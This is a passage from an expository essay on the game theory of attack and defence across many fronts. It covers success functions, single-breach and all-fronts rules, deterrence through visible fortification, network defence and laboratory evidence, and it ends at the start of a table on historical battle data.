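The defender can mass on one front that the attacker cannot predict. If the defender adds a dollar to that front, the attacker has to add a dollar to every front, because any of them could be the guarded one. With n fronts, matching the defender therefore costs the attacker n times as much, and the attacker can afford to do so every time only if it values the prize at least n times as much as the defender does. Guarding a second front would not help the defender, because the attacker sends the same force everywhere, and if that force beats the defender's larger force on one front, it will also beat a smaller one elsewhere.

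If the prize is worth more than n times as much to the attacker as to the defender, the roles reverse, so the attacker always attacks and the defender sometimes gives up. With four fronts and a prize worth five times as much to the attacker, the defender leaves every front empty 20% of the time, and the attacker wins 60% of the time.

The next table compares the two extremes when both sides value the prize equally.

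| Fronts | Attacks, r = 1 | Wins overall, r = 1 | Attacks, larger force always wins | Wins overall, larger force always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 10.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.9% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 5% | 2.5% |

Both at r = 1 and in the auction form, an attacker that values the prize as much as the defender does wins with a probability that falls roughly as 1/n. This similarity is surprising because the defender behaves so differently in the two cases. At r = 1 it spreads its effort thinly across every front and hopes to win one by luck, while in the auction form it gambles on defending one front strongly.

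Luck matters more to an attacker that wants to be nearly certain of winning. With four fronts, an attacker must value the prize 5.3 times as much as the defender does to have an even chance at r = 1, and 4 times as much in the auction form. For a 90% chance, it must value the prize 37 times as much at r = 1 and 20 times as much in the auction form.

### Values of r in between

Most real conflicts presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, where the theory is much weaker. For any r, Hausken's paper gives a solution in which both sides put fixed efforts into every front, and many later papers on backups, decoys and repeated attacks build on it. Kovenock and Roberson showed in a 2012 comment that this solution is often not an equilibrium, because one side would lose money and would rather spend nothing. If prizes and costs are equal, the solution can hold only if the number of fronts times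 r is at most 2, so with ten fronts r could be no higher than 0.2.

The problem is worse at r = 2. With two or more identical fronts, Kovenock and Roberson's two conditions, that neither the attacker nor the defender expects a loss, cannot both hold, whatever the prizes. This fits the fixed-budget calculation, in which a defender at r = 2 gains by massing in secret against a strong attacker.

The solution for r = 1 extends fairly easily to lower values of r. For r above 2, Kovenock and Roberson treat the auction form as the benchmark, since it gives the same expected payoffs in a single contest. Applying the auction form to many fronts is a plausible extrapolation. In 2012 they described the general case for r between 1 and 2 as an open question. In that range, it is probably safer to assume that R grows in proportion to the number of fronts. R grows more slowly at higher r only when the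 defender spreads its effort evenly, and a defender that can hide its forces has no reason to do that against a much stronger attacker.

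## When do many fronts help the attacker instead?

An attacker with an 80% chance on each of ten independent fronts wins all ten only 11% of the time. The defender's protection depends on three assumptions: the attacker must win on every front, luck on one front is unrelated to luck on another, and there is only one attempt. If any of these fails, additional fronts may protect the defender much less, or even help the attacker.

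### One breach is enough

A spy who wants to copy a company's files needs only one way into its network. In a single-breach attack like this, an attacker with probability s of winning on each of n independent fronts wins overall with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. With ten fronts, a 6.7% chance on each gives the attacker an even chance overall.

At r = 1, if both sides spread their effort evenly, the attacker then needs 7% of the defender's total effort for an even chance and 26% for a 90% chance. Even if the defender's effort counts triple on every front, 22% gives the attacker an even chance. At r = 2, the attacker does better by putting all its effort into one randomly chosen front. A defender spread evenly over ten fronts has a tenth of its effort there, so the attacker needs 10% of the defender's total effort for an even chance (R = 0.1).

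When both sides choose their effort, the results for all-fronts attacks apply with the two sides swapped. The defender's expected payoff falls to zero once there are enough fronts, even if it has an advantage on each. Clark and Konrad originally stated the result in this form. With four unbiased fronts, equal prizes and r = 1, the defender surrenders without making any effort two thirds of the time.

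Paarporn and Marden give a similar result for the case in which the larger force always wins and each side has a fixed average budget. A defender with n fronts does exactly as well as a defender with one front facing an attacker with n times the budget. With ten fronts, the defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for an even chance and 50 times for a 90% chance. The attacker puts everything on one randomly chosen front, while the defender has to cover them all. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) derives an upper limit on the defender's chances in a more complicated network by using attackers who concentrate on one random type of attack.

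### Fronts that fall together

Ten power lines may all depend on the same control software, and ten garrisons may all obey the same general. Suppose that with probability c the fronts share a weakness, so that a single contest decides all of them, and that otherwise they are independent. If the attacker's chance on any one front is s in both cases, its chance of winning them all is:

P = c s + (1 − c) s^n

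The parameter c is also the correlation between the outcomes on any two fronts. The table gives the attacker's overall chance for s = 0.8.

| Fronts | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 37% | 47% |
| 10 | 11% | 18% | 31.5% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 9% | 25% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 8% | 24% |

The attacker's chance never falls below c × s, however many fronts there are. At c = 0.3, going from ten fronts to fifty barely helps the defender, who would do better to look for the shared weakness.

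Links between fronts help an attacker much less if it wants to be nearly certain of winning. With ten fronts and r = 1, setting c to 0.3 lowers the R needed for an even chance from 13.9 to 8.5, but lowers the R needed for a 90% chance only from 94 to 68, because the attacker must still be strong enough to win when the fronts share no weakness. An attacker that can find out beforehand whether there is a shared weakness does better, since it can wait for one and then attack with an 80% chance of winning.

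*Defense in Depth* (2019) uses a different model of linked defences, in which the chance that every layer fails is the product of each layer's chance of failing, multiplied by a dependence factor f once for each layer after the first. With an f of about 1.13, this model gives the same 31.5% for ten layers as the shared-weakness model, but for twenty layers it gives 11% rather than 25%. Data on a few layers could fit both models, so such data would be a poor guide to the value of adding many more layers.

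In a single-breach attack, links help the defender. An attacker with a 20% chance on each of ten fronts breaks through somewhere 89% of the time if the fronts are independent, but only 68% of the time if c = 0.3. If c is 1, the number of fronts makes no difference under either rule. Chowdhury and Topolyan, in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, analyse a model of this kind, in which a single contest with r = 1 sets the strongest attacker's effort against the weakest defender's. If everyone values the prize equally, and each group's members coordinate on the outcome that is best for them, the attackers win half the time whether there are two defenders or twenty. Each additional defender still has to put effort into its own defence, while only one attacker makes any effort.

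### More than one attempt

If an attacker succeeds with probability P at each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in m attempts is 1 − (1 − P)^m. The attacker that takes all ten fronts 11% of the time has a 43% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts, and a 90% chance in 21. Repetition makes an all-fronts attack resemble a single-breach attack, because the defender has to win every time.

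Repeated attempts greatly reduce the advantage an attacker needs. With ten fronts and r = 1, a 90% chance of success in a single attempt takes 94 times the defender's effort. With five attempts, the attacker needs only a 37% chance at each to reach the same overall chance, which takes 9.5 times the defender's effort per attempt. Even if the attacker uses up all that effort each time, the total is 48 times what the defender commits to one attempt, about half the effort needed with a single attempt.

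The calculation assumes that nobody punishes a failed attacker and that the defender learns nothing from the attempt. If every failure has an even chance of ending the campaign, the 43% falls to 19%, and more attempts can never raise it above 19.4%. The result is almost the same if the attacker always survives but the defender learns enough from each failure to halve the attacker's chance at the next attempt.

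The attacker may also keep the fronts it has won and return only to the others, again with an 80% chance on each. It would then have a 66% chance of taking all ten fronts within two rounds and a 92% chance within three. If it had to start from scratch every round, those chances would be 20% and 29%. An all-fronts rule therefore protects the defender far better when all the fronts have to fall at once, as in a coup, than when the attacker can take them one by one over months.

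In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a defence that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker until the defender discovers the intrusion, after which the defender can repair everything. With n defences, each of which gives way with probability p at each attempt, the attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before it has broken them all. If u is the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, the formula for the attacker's chance of getting through undiscovered is:

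u^(n(1 − p)/p)

If an attacker must get through ten defences, and each attempt on a defence succeeds one time in ten, the attacker fails 90 times on average. If the defender notices 5% of those failures, the attacker gets through about 1% of the time. If the defender notices only 1%, the attacker gets through 40% of the time. A modest difference in the detection rate can therefore matter more than several additional defences.

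The formula also allows for many attackers, each of which has to break the defences on its own. If a hundred independent attackers each have a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The true risk in this model is probably higher, because the formula uses the average number of failures, and some attackers will be lucky and fail much less often. Allowing for that variation raises each attacker's chance from 1% to 2.4%, and the chance that at least one gets through from 63% to 91%.

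### One front at a time

Clark and Konrad assume that all the fronts are attacked at once. In *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games*, Baba (2012) lets an attacker who needs only one breach choose between attacking the fronts simultaneously and sequentially, and finds that it attacks them sequentially. If so, the simultaneous game would never arise in practice.

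For example, suppose there are two fronts, r = 1 and the prize is worth $1 million to each side. In a simultaneous attack, the attacker breaks through 75% of the time and expects to gain $500,000. Suppose instead that it attacks one front first, and both sides see the result before the second contest. If the defender holds the first front, the second contest is even, and each side expects to gain $250,000 from it. Holding the first front is therefore worth only $250,000 to the defender, while breaking through there is worth $750,000 more to the attacker than going on to the second. The defender puts less effort into the first contest than the attacker does and loses it 75% of the time. Overall, the attacker breaks through 87.5% of the time, and its expected gain rises to $672,000.

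Deck and Sheremeta (2012), in *Fight or Flight?*, study a longer version that they call the game of siege. The side that spends more in a battle wins it, and the defender has to win all n battles. Each battle still to come reduces the defender's expected gain by V_A, the prize's value to the attacker, so the defender should surrender at once if its own valuation, V_D, is no more than (n − 1) V_A. A defender that values the prize three times as much as the attacker does should fight a siege of three battles but surrender immediately if there are four.

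### Between one front and all of them

In many conflicts, the attacker must win more than one front but not all of them. The next table gives R for eleven independent, unbiased fronts at r = 1, with effort spread evenly across them.

| Fronts the attacker must win | R for a 50% chance | R for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 11 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Any 6 of 11 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Any 9 of 11 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
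| All 11 | 15.4 | 104 |

Most of the protection the all-fronts rule gives the defender comes from requiring the attacker to win the last few fronts too. If the attacker can afford to lose any two of the eleven, the R it needs for a 90% chance of winning falls from 104 to 8.5, slightly less than it would need on a single front. A modeller who assumes the attacker must win every front, when it could lose one or two and still succeed, will greatly overestimate the defender's safety.

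A majority rule magnifies whatever advantage a side has on each front, though the rule itself favours neither side. An attacker with a one-in-three chance on each front wins a majority of three fronts 26% of the time, but a majority of eleven only 12% of the time. Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, note that a side with a lasting disadvantage of this kind becomes ever less likely to win a majority as fronts are added. Eventually its expected prize is worth less than the effort of competing, and it would rather withdraw.

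Fan and colleagues also allow the prize to be divided according to the number of fronts won. As long as both sides make steady efforts, the chance of winning each front depends only on r and the two sides' costs, whichever division rule is used. The rule does affect how much effort they make and what a given number of victories is worth. One such rule splits the prize unless one side wins by a sufficient margin. If an unclear result instead left an incumbent in office, requiring a margin would favour the defender, as the "any 9 of 11" rule does.

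However, the two sides don't always choose steady efforts. Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes*, show that under majority rule, with r = 1 and equal costs, steady efforts hold with six fronts but not with seven. With six, each side would spend 15/32 of the prize, just under the half it expects to win. With seven, it would have to spend 35/64, which is more than half, so both sides randomise instead. If costs differ, only the side with the higher costs ever stays out altogether.

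In some contests, the winner depends on which fronts fall as well as how many. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender that has to keep at least one route through a network open, while the attacker has to cut every route. If there are three separate routes of four points each, and the attacker has a 20% chance of breaking each point, it breaks at least one of the twelve points 93% of the time but cuts all three routes only 21% of the time.

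Order can matter under majority rule too. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) discuss a discouragement effect in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, in which a side that falls behind in a series of battles cuts its effort and lets the leader win easily. An attacker that gets lucky early could therefore beat an equally strong opponent without much further fighting. The effect seems to depend on whether the sides can save what they don't spend. Klumpp and Konrad (2018) find in *Sequential Majoritarian Blotto Games* that when both sides have fixed budgets, each spends the same amount on every battle until one has a majority, so early wins do not change the chances in later battles.

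### What people do in the laboratory

Kovenock and colleagues tested the single-breach rule on 96 students. The attacker won by taking at least one of four targets; otherwise the defender won. Some students played at r = 1, and the others played the auction form. The prize was worth 200 tokens to the defender and either 40 or 80 to the attacker. Everyone played 20 rounds at each prize level against changing opponents, and switched roles halfway through. Each pair of figures below gives the prediction followed by the observed result.

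| Success function and attacker's prize | Attacker wins | Attacker hits at most one target | Defender covers all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1, prize 40 | 52%, 51% | 0%, 54% | 100%, 92% |
| r = 1, prize 80 | 74%, 68% | 0%, 51% | 83%, 84% |
| Auction, prize 40 | 40%, 33% | 100%, 89% | 100%, 87% |
| Auction, prize 80 | 69%, 68% | 100%, 81% | 62.5%, 62% |

The theory predicted who would win fairly well, but not how attackers would play at r = 1. They should have spread their effort over all four targets, but more than half the time they attacked one or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need to win, which is one. Concentrating on one target is the right strategy under the auction form, so the good fit there may not mean that students had worked out the theory.

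It is less clear that concentrating lowered attackers' earnings much. Among attackers who didn't overspend drastically, those who attacked one target could expect to earn about 3.8 tokens at the lower prize, compared with 6.7 for those who attacked all four. With the drastic overspenders included, the figures are 2.8 and 3.1, and at the higher prize concentrating did very slightly better.

Other experiments have found similar behaviour. In Baba's simultaneous games, attackers put everything on one front 30% of the time. In about half of Deck and Sheremeta's sieges that lasted at least three battles, the largest attack was at least ten times the next largest. By contrast, *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) reports support for all the major predictions when players tried to win as many fronts as possible. The single-breach rule therefore seems to draw people towards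 one target.

People also gave up much less often than they should have. Deck and Sheremeta's 96 students should have surrendered at once in two of the three versions of the siege, but they spent nothing in fewer than 5% of those opening battles. Such defenders won 27% of the four-battle sieges, although theory predicted they would win none, and they lost money on average. In the three-battle version where fighting made sense, they won 41% of the time, compared with a predicted 31%. Baba's players also overspent. The chance of winning was about as predicted in her simultaneous games, but the chance (presumably the attacker's) was lower than predicted in the sequential games.

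This stubbornness matters for all-fronts attacks too. Kovenock and colleagues called the players "participants" and the targets "boxes", so the player who had to win all four boxes could equally represent an attacker who must win on every front. In theory, such an attacker usually doesn't attack when the odds are bad. If real attackers are as reluctant to give up as these students, unprofitable attacks will be more common than the equilibrium models predict. But the students were playing for about $25 and had no reason to fear a failed attack, so the result may not apply to generals or governments.

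### Which rule does a conflict follow?

The number of fronts is usually easier to count than the rule is to identify. A few questions help.

- What does the attacker need in the end? One success may be enough to steal a secret or cause a disaster, but governing a country takes control of many places. The same opponents can follow different rules at different times. In an example from Chowdhury and Topolyan, a terrorist group needs only one successful attack, but while it is planning, the intelligence agencies need to uncover only one of its plots.
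- How many fronts can the attacker afford to lose? The difference between none and two can change R by a factor of ten.
- What do the fronts have in common? A shared supplier, password, commander or piece of software could make ten fronts behave like one.
- Do gains last? If a captured front stays captured while the attacker works on the rest, the fronts do not have to fall together.
- What happens after a failure? The attacker may lose everything, or may be able to try again before anyone notices.
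- Who chooses the time and place? *Tactics of Attack and Defense in Physical and Digital Environments* counts timing, location and method among the advantages of attacking, although it argues that defence in depth removes much of the benefit.
- Does the conflict have several stages? An attacker may need to break in at any one of ten points and then take control of all ten sites inside. With a 20% chance at each point of entry and an 80% chance at each site, it gets in 89% of the time but completes both stages only 9.6% of the time.

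## What do fortification and prepared defences add?

In most of the models so far, each side chooses its effort without knowing the other's. But an attacker can usually see a fortress and decide not to attack.

### The deterrence level

Suppose the defender spends y on defences, and the attacker sees them before choosing its own spending x. Let a be the attacker's efficiency, meaning the effective effort it gets from each unit of spending, where the defender gets 1. With r = 1 and the defender multiplier d, the attacker's chance is:

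p = a x / (a x + d y)

If the prize is worth v to the attacker, its expected gain is v p − x. One more unit of spending raises the expected prize by v × a d y / (a x + d y)². The first unit does the most, raising it by a v / (d y). If even the first unit returns no more than it costs, the attacker should spend nothing. It therefore stays out once d y is at least a v, and the deterrence level is:

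y = a v / d

With a prize of $1 million, d = 3 and a = 1, deterrence costs $333,333. If the attacker becomes ten times as efficient, deterrence costs $3.33 million, more than three times the prize's value to the attacker.

A defender may not want to spend the full deterrence level, y*. If it spends a smaller amount, y, the attacker's best response gives the attacker a 1 − (y/y*)^(1/2) chance of winning. Spending 1% less than y* therefore gives the attacker only about a 0.5% chance, so full deterrence is worth buying only if it costs no more than half of what the prize is worth to the defender. The table shows the defender's best choice when the prize is worth $1 million to each side and d = 3.

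| Attacker's efficiency a | Deterrence level | Defender's best spending | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $333,000 | $333,000 | 0% |
| 1.5 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0% |
| 3 | $1 million | $250,000 | 50% |
| 10 | $3.33 million | $75,000 | 85% |

Spending rises with the attacker's efficiency until a = 1.5 and falls after that, because each dollar of defence then buys less safety. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, find a similar pattern in a model of two states that arm against each other. As attacking becomes easier, the states need more arms to keep the peace, until they go to war. Once attackers have the advantage, making attack even easier tends to reduce spending on arms.

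### Why deterrence can fail suddenly

Suppose the defender has already built its $333,333 of defences and cannot quickly add to them. The attacker's efficiency can then rise towards 1 without leading to an attack, but once it passes 1, the attacker always attacks. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that the defences are much stronger than they need to be to deter an attack.

At r = 1, attacks are weak when deterrence first fails. The attacker wins 5% of the time at an efficiency of 1.1, 29% at 2 and 68% at 10. At r = 2, the change is much more abrupt. The formula squares effort, so a small attack achieves almost nothing and the attacker either stays away or attacks in strength. The deterrence level is then a v / (2 d^(1/2)), or $289,000 in the example. If the defences are slightly weaker than that, the attacker spends $500,000 and wins half the time.

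Below r = 1, no amount of defence deters, because a tiny attack always has a large enough chance of success to justify its tiny cost. This seems unrealistic, because real attacks usually have some fixed cost, such as planning or becoming known as an enemy. A fixed cost F makes deterrence possible at any r. At r = 1, it also reduces the defence needed to deter, but if defence falls just below that level, the attacker's chance of success jumps from zero to (F/v)^(1/2), where v is the value of the prize. With a fixed cost of $40,000 and a prize of $1 million, the defence needed falls by 36%, and the attacker's chance jumps to 20%.

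Whether an attacker is deterred depends on its own estimate of a and d, which may be wrong, so a defence strong enough to make an attack a mistake can still fail to prevent it. Bressler and colleagues list several invasions that the attackers expected to be swift but that turned into long wars of attrition, including Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980.

Defences also have to keep deterring attack over time. *Easy targets and the timing of conflict* (Bester and Konrad, 2003) models two rulers whose incomes fluctuate at random and who can each declare war in any period. The side that spends more wins and rules both territories from then on. The rulers may live in peace for a long time, but the stronger one attacks when the other's income falls low enough. If a defender has an independent 2% chance each year of falling below the strength needed for deterrence,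 there is a 64% chance that this happens at least once in 50 years.

Defences can become inadequate even when they are maintained. If attackers' efficiency grows by 7% a year, the deterrence level doubles in about ten years. Grossman lists the depreciation and obsolescence of fortifications among the factors that affect whether states can settle territorial disputes peacefully.

### What does visibility change?

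With the same prize, d = 3 and a = 1, a defender spends $187,500 when both sides choose at the same time, and its expected gain is $562,500. If it instead spends $333,333 openly, before the attacker chooses, it prevents the attack and raises its expected gain to $666,667.

Against an attacker with ten times the efficiency, visibility has the opposite effect and lowers the defender's spending. If both sides choose at the same time, each spends about $178,000 and the attacker wins 77% of the time. A defender that moves first spends only $75,000 and loses 85% of the time. It is still slightly better off, with an expected gain of $75,000 instead of $53,000, because the attacker also spends less when it sees weak defences.

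Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, model people who divide their resources among production, offensive weapons for seizing other people's property, and fortifications that only protect their own. They focus on what they call a nonaggressive equilibrium, where nobody has offensive weapons and all property is completely secure. In a model with a single all-purpose weapon, a side that arms for defence also becomes more able to attack, so its neighbours have reason to arm too. Fortifications do not threaten the neighbours, but the resources used to build them are no longer available for production.

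In *The Attack-and-Defense Conflict with the Gun-and-Butter Dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2024), both sides also produce, but they choose simultaneously. Each side divides a fixed endowment between guns and butter, and the attacker takes the defender's butter if it wins a contest with r = 1. If guns cost both sides the same, the attacker does best not to attack when the defender puts at least half its endowment into guns. But the model has no peaceful equilibrium, because a defender that expected peace would stop buying guns and then be worth attacking. In equilibrium, when the attacker has ample resources, the defender puts 28% of its endowment into guns and loses 53% of the time.

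If the defender in this model could buy its guns first and in full view, it would do best to buy enough to deter the attacker completely. It would then keep half its endowment for certain, compared with an expected 34% if both sides chose simultaneously.

The defender in this model can always afford to deter an attack, because every extra gun it buys leaves less butter to steal. But if the attacker's guns cost a tenth as much as the defender's, deterrence takes 91% of the defender's endowment. The defender would do better to spend half its endowment on guns and accept an attack, though it would then keep its butter only 32% of the time.

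A poor attacker can still be dangerous because it has little else to do with its resources. In one of Chowdhury and Topolyan's examples, the attacker has an eighth of the defender's endowment and guns cost both sides the same. The attacker spends its whole endowment on guns and the defender spends a quarter of its own, so the defender has twice as many guns but still loses a third of the time.

### Which parts of a network should the defender protect?

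A defender with many sites has to decide which ones to fortify. *How do you defend a network?* (Dziubiński and Goyal, 2017) studies this choice for networks of nodes joined by links, such as airports or pipelines. The defender pays to protect some nodes, and the attacker sees which ones and then pays to attack others. An attack always destroys an unprotected node and never a protected one. The value of each connected piece of the network rises more than proportionally with its size, so splitting the network does a lot of damage.

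Dziubiński and Goyal use two ideas from graph theory. A separator is a set of nodes whose removal splits the network into more pieces. A transversal is a set of nodes that includes at least one member of every separator in some collection. Protecting one node is enough to block a whole separator, so a defender can block every separator worth attacking by protecting a transversal. They prove that the best defence protects either a minimal transversal, meaning one with no unnecessary nodes, or every node. (If no separator is worth attacking, the minimal transversal can be empty.)

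The simplest example is a star, with one hub linked to three outer nodes. A connected piece is worth the square of the number of nodes in it, so the whole network is worth 16. If the attacker destroys the hub, the three outer nodes are disconnected and worth only 3 in total. Protecting a node costs 3.5.

| Cost of attacking a node | Defender protects | Attacker destroys | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
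| Above 13 | Nothing | Nothing | Whole network |
| 7 to 13 | The hub | Nothing | Whole network |
| 5 to 7 | The hub | One outer node | Three connected nodes |
| 1 to 5 | Nothing | The hub | Three isolated nodes |
| Below 1 | Every node | Nothing | Whole network |

As attacks become cheaper, the defender first adds protection, then stops protecting the network, and finally protects everything. It stops because guarding the hub isn't worth the cost if the attacker will destroy most of the outer nodes anyway. Once attacks are so cheap that the attacker would destroy the isolated nodes too, leaving the network unprotected would leave the defender with nothing.

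Sometimes the defender should leave a key node exposed and protect a larger set of other nodes, which Dziubiński and Goyal call a queen sacrifice, after the chess tactic. They also find that security can be very poor when each node's owner decides whether to pay for its own protection. Within a separator, each owner would rather someone else paid. Protection is also worth less to an owner if other separators remain unprotected, because an attack on one of those could still split the network.

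These results rely on perfect protection, which the researchers acknowledge is a substantial assumption. In Kovenock and Roberson's *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (2015), the larger force wins each node instead, and the attacker can't see the defences. A minimal cut set in their model is a set of nodes whose loss disconnects the network, with no unnecessary members. The attacker must win every node in at least one such set. To prevent this, the defender must hold at least one node in every set, so a set with many nodes gives it redundancy, but having many sets exposes it to more kinds of attack.

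For cut sets that don't overlap, a single number summarises the defender's position:

α = V_D / (V_A × S)

V_D is the value of the network's survival to the defender, and V_A is the value of its failure to the attacker. S is the sum of 1/n over all the cut sets, where n is the number of nodes in each. If α is at least 1, the attacker attacks with probability 1/α and wins half of its attacks. If α is below 1, it always attacks and wins with probability 1 − α/2.

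One of their networks is disconnected if it loses either of two key nodes, or all three nodes in a separate group. S is therefore 1 + 1 + 1/3, or 2.33. With equal prizes, the attacker wins 79% of the time. Adding one spare beside each of the two key nodes lowers this to 62.5%, while adding three spares to the group of three lowers it only to 77%.

The attacker attacks at most one cut set at a time. In this example, it picks each of the single nodes 43% of the time and the group of three 14% of the time. Even a well-backed-up part of the network needs some defence, because otherwise the attacker would always attack it.

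As a network gains cut sets, each set needs more nodes to keep the attacker's chance of success from rising. A network with five cut sets of five nodes each has an S of 1, the same as a single node, and the attacker's chance is 50%. A network with ten cut sets needs ten nodes in each to keep S at 1. With only five in each, S is 2 and the attacker's chance rises to 75%.

### Spare parts and successive layers

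Spare parts make an attacker divide its force, but it can attack layers of defence one at a time. The two are easy to confuse because the attacker has to defeat all of them in either case. To black out a city, for example, it has to cut all the power lines at the same time, whereas to reach a vault it can go through one door after another and use its full force at each.

Spare parts make deterrence much cheaper. Suppose there are n of them, r = 1, and the defender visibly spreads its spending evenly. To win each one with probability q, the attacker must spend (d y / a) × q / (1 − q) in total, and its expected prize is v × q^n. An attack can pay only if d y / (a v) is less than q^(n − 1) × (1 − q) for some q. That expression is largest at q = 1 − 1/n, so the deterrence level is:

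y = (a v / d) × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

| Parts the attacker must destroy | Deterrence level, compared with one part | Attacker's chance just after deterrence fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 3.9% | 35% |

With ten parts, the defender can deter an attacker 26 times as efficient for the same money. With four parts, no multiplier and a $1 million prize, the defender can deter an attack by spending about $105,000 where the attacker can see it. If both sides choose simultaneously, the defender spends the same amount in the all-fronts equilibrium but still loses the prize 10.5% of the time.

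However, deterrence that relies on spare parts fails more abruptly. An attacker facing ten parts stays away until it has about a one-in-three chance of destroying them all. If destroying any one part is enough for the attacker to succeed, the defender must defend every part at the full deterrence level, so ten parts need ten times as much defence as one.

Layers protect less well if the defender divides its forces among them. With ten layers, an attacker whose force survives each fight intact has to beat only a tenth of the defence at a time. At r = 1, it needs 1.4 times the defender's total effort for an even chance of getting through all ten, and 9.4 times for a 90% chance. Against ten spare parts, it would need 13.9 times the defender's total effort for an even chance and 94 times for a 90% chance.

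If the defenders can retreat from layer to layer without losses, the attacker faces their full strength at each one, and the larger figures apply again. Bressler and colleagues cite the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argues that the best defences usually work this way, giving up ground while keeping reserves ready to counterattack.

Even then, an attacker that commits resources to each layer only when it reaches that layer can stop after a failure. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each of ten layers, it will attack only about two of them on average. Layers therefore make success less likely, but failed attempts still don't use very much of the attacker's resources.

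### Attacks the defences were not built for

A larger budget may not help a defender that has prepared for the wrong attack. Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues (2005), in *Managing asymmetric conflict*, model an incumbent, such as a government or dominant firm, that commits itself to one way of fighting. Challengers with a small, fixed amount of effort see this and choose how different their own methods will be. Both sides then decide whether to attack. If only the challengers attack, the incumbent's chance of winning is:

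y / (x + y + t)

Here y is the incumbent's effort, x is the challengers' effort, and t is the degree of differentiation, meaning how far the challengers depart from what the incumbent prepared for. Differentiation works like a head start for the attacker, but the challengers choose more of it when the incumbent makes more effort, so the incumbent can't overcome it by trying harder.

The challengers limit their differentiation, even though it uses no resources in the basic model, because too much would make the incumbent better off attacking as well. The incumbent's attack would cancel their advantage but destroy more of the prize. They therefore stop at the point where the incumbent is just willing to keep defending.

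Suppose 80% of the prize survives if only the challengers attack, and 60% if both sides do. The challengers can then lower the incumbent's chance of winning to three quarters of what it would be without differentiation, so they win at least 25% of the time however much effort the incumbent makes. A quarter of the surviving 80% is 20% of the original prize, so no amount of effort by the incumbent will deter them if peace gives them 20% or less. The table gives the effort needed for deterrence as a multiple of the challengers' effort.

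| Challengers' share in peace | Without differentiation | With differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 5 |
| 20% | 3 | No amount is enough |

As an example of differentiation, Dunne and colleagues describe how the IRA responded to British counter-terrorism by moving from military targets in Northern Ireland to civilian targets in Britain, and then to commercial targets in the City of London.

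In the model, the incumbent could also prevent an attack by offering the challengers more in peacetime, if it can make the promise credible. Another way is to make new methods more expensive to adopt, for instance by controlling the spread of certain technologies. If the fixed cost of a new method is high enough, the deterrence level falls back to what it would be without differentiation.

The model assumes that the incumbent cannot adapt, and the case against fixed defences is weaker if it can. The result also requires the challengers to judge exactly how far they can go before the incumbent counterattacks, and Dunne and colleagues admit that small errors here could be catastrophic for either side. Still, in the model lock-in harms even a competent incumbent with full information, and real incumbents are often neither competent nor fully informed.

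### Does more spending on both sides help the defender?

In Dunne and colleagues' model, challengers can always find a way round the defences. But if the number of ways to attack is limited, a defender with enough resources can eventually cover them all. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* bases its account of growing investment on this possibility. At first, more investment helps the attacker exploit places where the defender has relatively little coverage. Beyond some point, the defender begins to cover the whole area open to attack.

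The paper's simplest example is a border wall. A wall along half the border is of little use because the attacker goes round it, so completing the wall much more than doubles its value. The paper's real case is the Maginot Line, which France didn't extend along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. In 1940 Germany attacked through the gap. The defence might have done notably better if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

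A calculation about software shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender has missed. Both sides search independently, and each has the same chance of finding any given flaw. If that chance is 5%, the attacker succeeds 38% of the time. If more searching raises it to 50%, the attacker succeeds 94% of the time. But at 95%, the attacker's success rate falls back to 38%, and at 99% it is below 10%.

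By contrast, a head start matters less as both sides commit more. The final decline in the attacker's chance depends on the defender being able to find and fix nearly every flaw. If one flaw in ten is of a kind that only the attacker can find, the attacker's chance settles at about 65% instead of falling towards zero. The defender may also never catch up if programmers keep adding new flaws.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* gives general conditions sufficient for such a rise and fall in the attacker's chances. It argues that these conditions probably do not hold for missile defence but may hold for defence against drone swarms. It also predicts that progress in AI and robotics will act partly as an increase in scale, because each side will be able to deploy more weapons and find more software flaws. The effect on security would then depend on how close defenders already are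 to covering everything, and on whether AI also reveals new kinds of attack.

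## How large have defenders' advantages been in war and in seizures of power?

Battles are the best source of values for r and d, because historians have often recorded who fought, how many men each side had and who won. Coups and conquests resemble the overthrow of an institution more than battles do, but the size of each side is usually a guess.

### How much do numbers decide battles?

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated r from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and 188 engagements of the Second World War. The seventeenth-century records list the sizes of the winning and losing armies. Entering every battle from the winner's side would have left no defeats to compare with the victories, so Hwang chose at random whether to enter each battle as a win for one army or a loss for the other. Hwang then used a logistic regression, which fits a straight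 line relating the logarithm of the odds of winning to the logarithm of the force ratio, and r is the slope of that line. Extra terms allow for armies and wars that did better or worse than expected from their numbers.

| Battles | Measure of strength | Decisiveness r | 95% range for r | R for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
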